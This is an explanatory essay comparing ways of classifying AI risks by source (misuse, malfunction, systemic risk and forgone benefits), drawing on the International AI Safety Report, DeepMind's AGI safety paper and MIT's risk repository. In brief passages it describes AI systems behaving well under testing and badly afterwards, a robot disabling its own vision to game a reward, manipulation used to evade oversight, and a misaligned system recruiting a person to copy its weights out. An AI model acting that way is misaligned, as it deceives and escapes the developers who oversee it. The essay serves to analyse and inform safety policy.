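# Classifying AI security risks by source, and whether inaction counts as a risk

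## What it means to sort AI risks by source

Governments, companies and researchers classify the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to decide what to monitor, fund and forbid. A classification by source groups risks by what triggers the harm. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write malicious software is one source of risk, and a self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian is another. Some classifications also include the decision not to use AI, or to delay using it, because people then miss benefits they could have had. Institutions disagree about whether this counts as a risk, largely because they define "risk" differently.

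### Source, type of harm, severity and victim

When a hospital loses power because the local grid has failed, the event can be classified by type of harm (physical and economic), severity (well below a pandemic), or who is hurt (patients). These classifications don't identify the source. A hostile state may have used AI to attack the grid, or an AI system that balances the load may have made an error without any attacker involved.

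Sorting AI risks by source is useful because the source usually determines the remedy. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six commonly discussed risks, including cyber offence, environmental risk and weapons of mass destruction, along seven dimensions. Several of these concern source: whether anyone intended the harm, whether the AI succeeded at something unwelcome or failed at something useful, and whether a human or an AI acted. Chin lists identity checks on customers and stronger security around the model as remedies for intended harm, and better accountability and analysis of the causes of past incidents as remedies for unintended harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) extends the argument to funding. Funders who distinguish accidental failures from deliberate attacks can pay for robustness testing to address the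 failures, and for adversarial modelling and cryptographic defences to address the attacks.

Risks from the same source can differ in severity. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) separates "catastrophic" risks, which are improbable but enormous, from "societal" ones such as job displacement and misinformation. Misuse can be either, since a fraudster and a bioterrorist are both malicious users. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accordingly classifies risks separately by cause and by severity, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on which risks were most severe and who was most vulnerable to them.

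In practice, lists of sources and harms get mixed. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, point to a Microsoft taxonomy that classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. A missing fail-safe is a source, or part of one, because it hurts nobody until something goes wrong. Some events also have no clear source. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes that when AI disrupts an economic or political system, responsibility spreads over so many actors that the upstream cause is hard to identify, even if each AI system works properly and each user behaves well.

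Papers also define "security" differently. Chua and colleagues use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks, and "AI safety" to mean preventing unintended harm, though they note that some experts want safety to include making use of AI's benefits. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines security more broadly, to include deliberate misuse of AI against other targets.

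### Forgone benefits, unintended outcomes and misuse

The Khazanah Research Institute, a policy institute in Kuala Lumpur, has published a scheme that includes inaction alongside the two more usual sources of AI risk. *AI Governance in Malaysia* (Tan, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gathers the views of people who work on AI policy in the country and identifies three categories of risk. *What AI Risks Concern Malaysia?* (Gong and Khoo, 2025) explains them: a country can be left behind if it adopts AI too slowly, AI can cause unintended harm, and people can use it maliciously. More generally, these are forgone benefits, unintended unsafe outcomes and deliberate misuse.

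Gong and Khoo explain being left behind through "large opportunity costs of not adopting AI". An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice gives up, which here consists of higher productivity, more scientific research and better health. They also include a different kind of harm, in which established firms lose business to digitally competent rivals and countries' exports lose ground to countries with more AI. A clinic that never acquires a diagnostic tool is no worse off than it was last year, so calling its situation a loss depends on counting a benefit that never arrived. A factory that loses its customers to an automated competitor has suffered an ordinary loss, caused by somebody else's use of AI.

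The category of unintended harm is broad. Gong and Khoo include image generators that depict doctors as men and nurses as women, the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in 2018, and American lawyers who submitted briefs citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They also include unemployment from automation, which involves no malfunction. The excerpts from the institute's study in The Edge Malaysia's *Clarity on AI's impact crucial for governance framework* (2025) divide the category into accidental risks, which come from technical failure or poor design, and structural risks, which come from the way AI changes economic and political relationships. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead puts systemic risks in a separate category, alongside misuse and malfunctions. Readers comparing the two classifications therefore need to check where each one places job losses.

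Malicious use covers cyberattacks, fraud and autonomous weapons, and also conduct that may be legal but is ethically doubtful, such as some uses of deepfakes. The institute's main worry here is that AI lowers the cost of once-expensive attacks enough for many more people to attempt them.

The Malaysian researchers also exclude "readiness" from the list of risks. They argue that low public awareness, a shortage of skills and poor coordination between agencies make AI risks worse but are not AI risks themselves. This distinction is hard to maintain for the risk of being left behind, because Gong and Khoo attribute slow adoption to a lack of use cases, concerns about cost and unsuitable models, and at least the first two look much like a lack of readiness.

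Like Malaysia, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, lists inaction as a risk, in its case for public administration. The OECD's *AI in Government* includes "risks of inaction" alongside operational failures, exclusion and public resistance, on the grounds that officials who focus too heavily on harms may give up safe uses with high benefits.

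### Two definitions of risk

Whether a forgone benefit counts as a risk depends on the definition of risk. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk-management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Chin adopts this definition for AI, along with the standard's definition of a risk source as an element that "has the potential to give rise to risk". Harm does not appear in either definition. If a ministry's objective is fewer blackouts, deciding not to use a useful tool affects that objective, just as using a faulty one does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws on ISO 31000 in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which also allows for consequences that are positive, negative or both.

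Defining risk in terms of objectives also has limits. The definition covers only uncertain outcomes, so a benefit that a state was certain to lose would count as a loss rather than a risk. It also allows people to list forgone benefits as risks but doesn't require them to. Chin, for example, starts from the ISO definition but traces only pathways that end in harm.

The harm-only sense is narrower. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) defines AI risks as the probability of harm "arising from the development or deployment of AI models or systems", combined with the severity of that harm. A forgone benefit therefore counts only if it is a harm and results from building or using AI. A patient who dies of a tumour that an AI system would have spotted has suffered harm, but because no one deployed the system, the death falls outside the definition.

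Most technical definitions resemble this one. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, report that the dominant approaches combine the probability of an unwanted event with the magnitude of its consequences, as the European Union's AI Act also does. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) describes a formula common in national security work, in which risk is a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. A missed opportunity involves no threat, so it has no obvious place in this formula.

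Zanotti and colleagues break risk into hazard (the source of potential harm), exposure (who or what it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly they would suffer). A state can't remove the hazard of a volcano, but it can limit exposure by refusing building permits on the slopes. With a technology, the state can sometimes remove the hazard altogether, as several countries did when they banned asbestos. Under the harm-only definition of risk, an effective ban on an AI system reduces the risk from that system to zero, but under the objectives definition the ban may itself be a source of risk.

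None of this makes the harm-only definition a mistake. Bengio's report states that it does not aim to assess the benefits of AI, and others can still weigh them. The report does cover some benefits. It includes the use of AI to reduce AI's own risks, so a tool that blocks AI-assisted attacks would fall within its scope. It also lists a "global AI divide" among systemic risks, which counts unequal access to AI's benefits as a risk.

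### Failing to use AI and failing to regulate it

"Risk of inaction" has a second common meaning, close to the reverse of the OECD's. In a briefing paper for the British government, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) called for decisive policy measures and warned that further delay could let AI risks turn into widespread harms. They feared that a government would fail to protect people from AI, whereas the OECD fears that a government will fail to use it. An official who hears only the phrase therefore cannot tell whether it calls for faster safeguards or faster adoption.

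One text can use both meanings. The Edge Malaysia introduces the institute's findings as evidence of an "urgent need for regulatory action". It later calls "the cost of inaction" significant, in a passage about countries that are slow to adopt AI.

In *Finding the Right Balance*, Tan and Nik Sharifulden (2025) use the Malaysian categories to connect the two failures. Too much regulation may slow adoption and leave the country behind, while too little exposes it to unintended harm and malicious use. They recommend a fairly soft approach for now and possibly tighter law later. This is reasonable as a first approximation, but more regulation does not always mean less use. Tan and Nik Sharifulden observe that law can encourage adoption, for instance when updated intellectual property rules make clear which uses are lawful. A government can also use AI eagerly while barely regulating it. Chua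 and colleagues describe Myanmar as a country with no AI-specific rules, whose military government uses facial and licence-plate recognition that critics say serves to identify dissidents.

The two tasks do compete for officials' time. Chua and colleagues found that Southeast Asian governments with limited capacity tend to see AI's economic promise as fairly certain and the science of AI safety as unsettled, and that safety policy "takes a backseat".

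### An invented example: a power grid

The following figures are invented. A state expects 10 breaches of its power grid in a year. An AI tool that finds flaws in the grid's software would cut the number to 6. The tool would also malfunction and cause 1 outage, and attackers who got hold of it would carry out 2 attacks they could not have managed without it.

| Incidents in a year | Without the tool | With the tool |
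|---|---|---|
| Breaches the tool could prevent | 4 | 0 |
| Breaches it could not prevent | 6 | 6 |
| Outages from malfunction | 0 | 1 |
| Attacks through misuse | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

A register that lists only the harms of using the tool has two entries, malfunction and misuse, which together account for 3 new incidents. An official who relies only on that register refuses the tool. A register that counts inaction also lists the 4 breaches that refusal would let through, and because 4 is more than 3, the comparison favours using the tool. The 4 breaches must be counted only once, since a common objection to counting inaction is that forgone benefits get counted twice. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, applies the same subtraction to whole countries, arguing that the value of AI depends on how much of the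 benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption.

The result is fragile, because the totals would be equal if the tool prevented 3 breaches instead of 4. The table also treats every incident as equally bad, which is rarely true. Let *b*, *o* and *m* stand for the damage from one ordinary breach, one outage and one attack through misuse. The tool is worth using only if 4*b* is greater than *o* + 2*m*. If *b* and *o* are both 1, the tool does more harm than good once *m* exceeds 1.5. Counting inaction as a risk adds the prevented breaches to the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether the tool is worth using.

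The answer also depends on the baseline, the situation against which one measures gains and losses. The table compares the tool with doing nothing. Suppose the state could instead hire engineers who would find enough of the flaws by hand to reduce breaches to 7 a year, without causing any new incidents. The state could then refuse AI without neglecting the grid. It would have 7 incidents a year with the engineers and 9 with the tool, so choosing the tool instead of the engineers would have an opportunity cost of 2 incidents a year.

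## The International AI Safety Report: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

The leading international classification of AI risks by source, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has no category for inaction. The report, published in February 2026, is the second full edition of a series that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, and makes no policy recommendations.

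### Three categories and eight risks

In malicious use, someone deliberately uses AI to hurt others. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, used the same three categories but covered more risks under them.

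| Category | Risks in the 2026 edition | Further risks in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, sexual deepfakes and other criminal content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | None |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable output; loss of control over AI systems | Bias |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; weakened human autonomy | Global divide in AI research; market concentration; environmental damage; loss of privacy; copyright infringement |

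The list shrank because Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left broader concerns such as bias and privacy to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. A risk's absence from the 2026 list therefore doesn't mean the experts thought it was small.

The word "systemic" can also mislead, because the European Union's AI Act uses it for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm by any mechanism. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may pose a systemic risk under the Act but a malicious-use risk in the report.

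Bengio and colleagues say that their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", as their chapter on manipulation shows. They classify manipulation as malicious use, since fraudsters and propagandists use AI to change what people believe. But they also describe companion apps that developers optimised to keep users engaged, which can foster psychological dependence without anyone intending it. They add that manipulative content could help an AI system evade human oversight, which would be a malfunction, and that its spread could erode public trust in information, which would be a systemic risk. In one experiment they cite, people shifted their beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, against 9 after talking to another person. The experiment measured a capability that is the same whichever category the eventual harm falls into.

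### Benefits as something that harm puts at risk

The report mentions the benefits of AI in health care, research and education but, like its predecessors, doesn't weigh them against the risks, although the 2025 edition notes that sound policy has to consider both. Where the report does bring benefits into its argument, it presents them as dependent on safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse, malfunctions and systemic disruption can "erode trust and impede adoption". In a foreword to the 2025 edition, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, predicted "no adoption of this technology without safety".

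Distrust explains some non-use, but probably not most of it, because it is unlikely to account for the wide gap between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The 2025 edition of the report attributes much of the related gap in AI research to unequal access to computing power, which is far more limited in most low- and middle-income countries.

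The series once came closer to treating missed benefits as a risk. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* of 2024, Bengio asked for more detail in the next edition on the global divide in access to AI's benefits. The 2025 edition took up a narrower problem, the concentration of AI research and development in China and a few Western countries. The harms it described were dependence on those countries and, according to some experts, greater inequality. The 2026 edition lists neither problem among its systemic risks. The divide dropped off the list when the scope narrowed, and nobody seems to have decided against counting missed benefits.

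### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change faster than researchers can study their effects, so officials often have to decide before they have good evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. According to the 2025 edition, academic cheating with AI went from negligible to widespread within a year, which is less time than major legislation usually takes.

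Rules based on computing power show how early action can go wrong. Some governments require developers to take extra precautions if the computing power used to train a model exceeds a threshold. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer. A model can therefore become more capable without crossing the threshold.

Testing before release doesn't remove the dilemma either. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the more reliable models on standard tests. Companies also keep private much of what they know about their systems, so officials may lack even the evidence that already exists.

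"Acting" in this dilemma means regulating AI. The risk of acting too early is bad policy. A policy that keeps a useful system from patients would presumably count as bad, but Bengio and colleagues don't list the lost benefit separately. The 2025 edition describes two ways of easing the dilemma, and the omission matters when comparing them. A government can let people use a system until specified evidence of danger triggers restrictions, or it can require the developer to show that the system is safe before releasing it. Under the second approach, users go without the system's benefits from the first day, even if it later turns out to be harmless.

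### From accidents and misuse to structure

The three categories grew out of an older division between accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poorly designed AI systems. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way, and if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. While still learning, it may push a wet mop into an electrical socket. The paper distinguished accidents from problems of security, privacy, fairness and economic impact, which it called important but did not address.

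Amodei and colleagues also encountered a small version of the baseline problem. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for any difference between the results of its actions and what would have happened had it done nothing. But doing nothing can itself be disruptive, for instance if the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. They suggest comparing the robot's behaviour with a course of action known to be safe, even if it isn't the best one.

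By 2019 the prevailing approach divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this division missed a great deal. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers then concentrate on punishing culprits, restricting dangerous tools and writing ethical guidelines for engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them to look further back, at the incentives and surroundings that made that step likely. They compared this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set it off.

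Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a structural cause but doesn't prove that the railways were one.

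The equivalent example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it easier to locate hidden missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and strike first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is.

What looks like an ordinary accident can also have structural causes. Gong and Khoo list the fatal Uber crash of 2018 as unintended harm, and early commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a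 new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

To tell the perspectives apart, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would fall significantly if one person or organisation behaved differently. In the Uber case, the victim would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake on, which makes the crash look like a failure by particular people. But the same pressures could still have led other engineers to take other shortcuts. This mixed result fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's proposal to add the structural perspective to the other two rather than replace them.

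The 2026 report adopts only part of that proposal. Its systemic category covers AI's effects on society, such as its effects on jobs. Its chapter on risk management covers the pressures that lead companies and competing states to release AI before testing it properly, and describes them as obstacles to controlling the other risks.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that a structural perspective could also apply to AI's benefits, but they don't develop the idea. Their test works well on inaction. If a minister bans a useful diagnostic tool, reversing that one decision restores the benefit. If hospitals can't use the tool because they store their records in incompatible formats, and no supplier profits from fixing this, changing one hospital's decision achieves very little.

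### Google DeepMind's four areas and their remedies

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind are more explicit about why they divide risks as they do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers severe harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as able as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They put two pathways to harm in the same area if similar measures would prevent both.

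| Area | What drives the harm | Example | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user wants to cause harm | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with AI's help | Training the model to refuse, monitoring users, restricting access, guarding the model against theft |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | A system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Better oversight during training, limits on what the system itself can reach |
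| Mistakes | The system does not know that its action will cause harm | A system running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance | Testing, automatic safety checks, gradual deployment, avoiding use where the stakes are extreme |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | People gradually hand political and economic decisions to AI | New norms and institutions |

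Shah and colleagues differ most from the International AI Safety Report in dividing malfunctions into mistakes and misalignment. Ordinary safety engineering works against mistakes because the system doesn't conceal them. A misaligned system might behave well during a test and badly afterwards, so developers need defences closer to those they would use against a dishonest employee.

Whether a harm counts as a mistake or as misalignment then depends on what it means for a system to "know" something. Shah and colleagues use the word broadly, for any cause of the harm that lies in the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict. If a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake, because the cause lies outside the system. The cleaning robot that switches off its own vision is misaligned under this definition, because the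 fault lies in the reward it received, although Amodei and colleagues had called the same behaviour an accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats accidents as something that makes misuse, misalignment and systemic risks worse, rather than as a separate category.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, also sorts risks by remedy. It separates attacks from unintentional failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. Sorting by remedy works less well for structural risks. Shah and colleagues concede that each of these often needs its own solution, so their fourth area holds the risks that don't fit the other three.

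### Does inaction have remedies of its own?

Shah and colleagues don't include inaction among their risk areas. They point out that AGI could harm nobody if nobody built it, but reject this solution because it would sacrifice the benefits. They argue that decisions to forgo those benefits require "significant evidence and careful consideration". Developers face the same problem on a small scale when they train a chatbot, since one that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Forgone benefits therefore count as a drawback of safety measures, and where they are large, Shah and colleagues want a careful cost-benefit analysis. Their employer sells AI and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the point about the chatbot holds regardless.

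Inaction is a remedy in one case. Shah and colleagues say one way to prevent severe mistakes is to keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could be disastrous. They cite the agreement between the US and Chinese leaders that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

If risks should be classified by their remedies, however, there is a fair case for giving inaction its own category. Suppose a public hospital doesn't use a diagnostic system because it can't afford the computers. The remedy is money, procurement or shared computing facilities, and none of the measures in the table would help. Restricting access to approved users, a standard defence against misuse, could add another barrier if the hospital failed to qualify.

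The remedies can conflict directly in the case of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio and colleagues note that these models particularly help people and organisations with few resources, but that developers can't recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily. Releasing one widens access for both the hospital and the criminal. According to the 2025 edition, experts broadly agree that such a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives such as closed models. Its benefits could be judged similarly, by what the hospital could do with the new model that it couldn't do already.

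The case for a separate category is weaker when people avoid AI because they don't trust it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) identifies worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its priorities include confining agents to controlled environments, protecting them from hidden instructions planted by attackers, and designing tests that better predict performance in real use. These measures prevent malfunctions and misuse, and they also give a cautious hospital a reason to buy AI agents. Similarly, training staff helps people start using AI and addresses a cause of harm in the 2025 edition, which notes that users with little knowledge of AI are often unaware of a product's limitations.

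So the remedy depends on why AI goes unused. Lack of money or equipment calls for measures that appear nowhere else in DeepMind's scheme, while distrust calls mostly for safety work that developers should be doing anyway. A government that put both under "inaction" would group problems with different solutions, which Shah and colleagues set out to avoid. They use their principle to sort pathways to harm, so it can't show that a missed benefit is a harm, which still depends on how risk is defined.

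### When a system recruits an accomplice

Shah and colleagues warn that their own areas overlap. In their example, a misaligned AI system persuades a malicious person to help it copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the developer's computers. The event is misuse because the person acts deliberately, and it is also misalignment because the system started the plan against its developer's wishes. Under the International AI Safety Report's categories, it would be both malicious use and a malfunction.

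Remedies designed only for misuse or only for misalignment can miss the other half of the problem. A filter for dangerous user requests may find nothing, because here the request comes from the system. Limits on what the system can reach may fail if the accomplice is an employee who already has the necessary permissions. Reducing the number of people who can copy the weights on their own would help in either case. Shah and colleagues recommend combining both sets of remedies but leave open whether combined risks need special measures. An organisation with separate teams for misuse and misalignment would have to make sure somebody tests the two together.

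Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, argues that a mix of human misuse and AI misalignment is a natural way for AI to cause disaster. Grace imagines a man called Bob whose AI system offers him a thriving business in return for future resources that he doesn't care about. Bob accepts, and everyone else is worse off. The outcome requires both a selfish human and a misaligned system, so neither can be singled out as the source. This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how common such cases will be, but mixed descriptions are frequent in the literature. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled at MIT, found that authors consistently present misuse as human and intentional, but attribute loss of privacy and overreliance on AI to both humans and AI, and to both intent and accident.

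Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, goes further and considers the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change. On this view, competitive pressure and negligence matter more than whether anybody intended the harm. Krueger presents these as quick thoughts and gives no figures to support the estimate. If the estimate is right, sorting risks by intent would direct most effort towards the wrong remedies.

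Inaction overlaps with the other sources too. Shah and colleagues list using AI to quickly repair flaws in critical infrastructure as one defence against misuse. In the invented example of the power grid, a criminal might use AI to carry out one of the 4 breaches that the state could have prevented with its tool. Under a classification without inaction, that breach counts as misuse, and the unused tool appears, if at all, as a missing safeguard.

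## The MIT risk repository and the experts who ranked its risks

*The AI risk repository* describes how Peter Slattery and nine colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, collected other people's classifications of AI risk into one public database. The March 2026 version of the paper lists 1,725 risks, and the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the number of source documents as 74. An earlier version of the paper had 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The team sorted the risks into 24 subdomains, which 272 experts ranked in 2025. None of the subdomains covers forgone benefits, so the ranking leaves out inaction.

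### How the team built the database

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, an index of academic research, and seven preprint databases. The search terms combined AI with words for a classification or review and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search, citations and expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' decisions put the most promising records first, so the reviewers stopped after 7,945 titles and abstracts, when they were unlikely to find more relevant documents. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The team added 22 more by March 2025 and another 9 by December, following later recommendations.

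Five researchers copied each document's categories and subcategories of risk into the database, keeping the original wording where they could. The 1,725 entries therefore include repeats of the same risk. More than half of the documents list loss of privacy, for example.

The team then coded each entry by cause, using a scheme adapted from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The coders asked whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. They could answer all three questions for 1,480 entries.

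| Question | Shares of coded entries | Both, other or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what caused it? | Human 38%, AI 42% | 20% |
| Was it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35% | 30% |
| When did it arise? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% |

"Intentional" here covers any outcome that one would expect from the pursuit of a goal, whether a person's or an AI system's. The coders therefore marked as intentional 52% of the entries about AI systems pursuing their own goals against human wishes. The International AI Safety Report would class most of these as malfunctions, because no person wanted the harm. The 35% is therefore not an estimate of how much of the literature concerns misuse.

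The most common combination of actor, intent and timing is intentional human action after deployment, which is close to malicious use and accounts for 18% of the entries. The second is unintentional action by an AI system after deployment, which is close to malfunction and accounts for 14%. Together they cover only about a third of the entries.

Sorting by source works well for some subjects. The coders marked 89% of the entries on disinformation and surveillance as intentional, and 78% of those on unfair discrimination as unintentional. It works badly for the concentration of power, where 35% of entries were intentional, 33% unintentional and 31% neither or unclear. Documents also differ on whether humans or AI systems cause people to lose control over their own lives. Both subjects concern the effects of wide use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had argued that looking for a culprit or a faulty machine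 misses much of the cause of such effects.

Some of the ambiguity comes from how people write about AI. The coders recorded what each document stated and didn't guess at intent, so a vague description went into the last column even if its cause was plain. One person coded each entry, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code the entries the same way. The shares measure how often documents list a type of risk, which may have little to do with how often the harm occurs or how bad it is.

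### Seven domains and no place for forgone benefits

A second scheme sorts the entries by type of harm into seven domains, which contain the 24 subdomains. The last column of the table below gives the subdomain in each domain that comes closest to describing a forgone benefit.

| Domain | Share of entries | Share of documents | Closest to a forgone benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% | AI works less well for some groups, who benefit less |
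| Privacy and security | 13% | 67% | None |
| Misinformation | 5% | 47% | None |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% | None |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 77% | A few people or firms gain most of the power and benefits |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% | People distrust systems they can't understand, and some refuse to adopt them |

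Distributing benefits unfairly is different from everyone losing them. Suppose that only expensive private hospitals have an AI tool that finds tumours early. The repository has a subdomain for this inequality. If the health ministry then bans the tool everywhere, the inequality disappears, so the ban looks like a reduction in risk, even though private patients are worse off and nobody is healthier.

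The repository has a subdomain for failing to regulate AI, named "governance failure" and defined as rules and oversight that don't keep pace with the technology. About 27% of the documents mention it. The repository therefore includes only one of the two meanings of "risk of inaction", the risk of having too few safeguards, and leaves out the risk of using AI too little.

The team's definition of risk explains much of this. It follows the Society for Risk Analysis in defining AI risk as the possibility of "an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. Like other harm-only definitions, this one leaves little room for forgone benefits. The coders discarded 87 entries that didn't meet the definition, including one that named regulation but didn't describe how regulation itself was a risk. A document that blamed a rule for blocking a useful product might have had a better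 chance of inclusion, but its argument would still have had to fit a definition written for harms from AI.

The repository's lack of a category for inaction also partly reflects the literature. Only 12 of the 74 documents define risk explicitly. Two of these, including Chin's, use the objectives sense, which allows for forgone benefits, and most of the others refer to harms, hazards or negative outcomes. How the team developed its domains also suggests that few documents list inaction as a risk. The team began with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models and added categories whenever entries didn't fit. It created a subdomain for the welfare of AI systems even though only two documents discuss it. If even a few documents had listed forgone benefits, and those entries had met the definition, the team would probably have added a category for them.

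The selection of documents may have removed some that count inaction as a risk. The team excluded studies of risks in a single place or sector, and anything not in English. The Malaysian scheme, which lists being left behind as a risk, might well have been excluded because it concerns one country. Individual entries could still mention lost benefits in passing, because the coders assigned each entry only to the subdomain that fitted it best.

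The team also cares about the benefits of AI. One reason it built the repository is that it hopes a shared list of risks will help governments avoid "premature or overly broad restrictions". But the repository does not include such restrictions among its risks.

### How 272 experts ranked the list

The database records which risks people write about, but not how likely or severe they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap with a Delphi study of the 24 subdomains. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they read anonymous summaries of each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a prominent colleague, and repetition helps clear up misunderstandings about the questions.

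The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Among those who named their employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. About four in five were from Europe or North America.

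Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this first for a "business as usual" future without new AI-specific safeguards, and then for one in which governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy.

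These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
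| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within this group means little, since the averages differ by at most 0.05. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic safeguards, only five remained above 10%: the three in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The 21.5% chance of catastrophe covers large enough financial losses as well as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and that worried people may be more willing to answer such a survey. Their results agree only loosely with those of forecasting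 platforms, to within an order of magnitude, so an estimate of 20% could correspond to one of about 2%.

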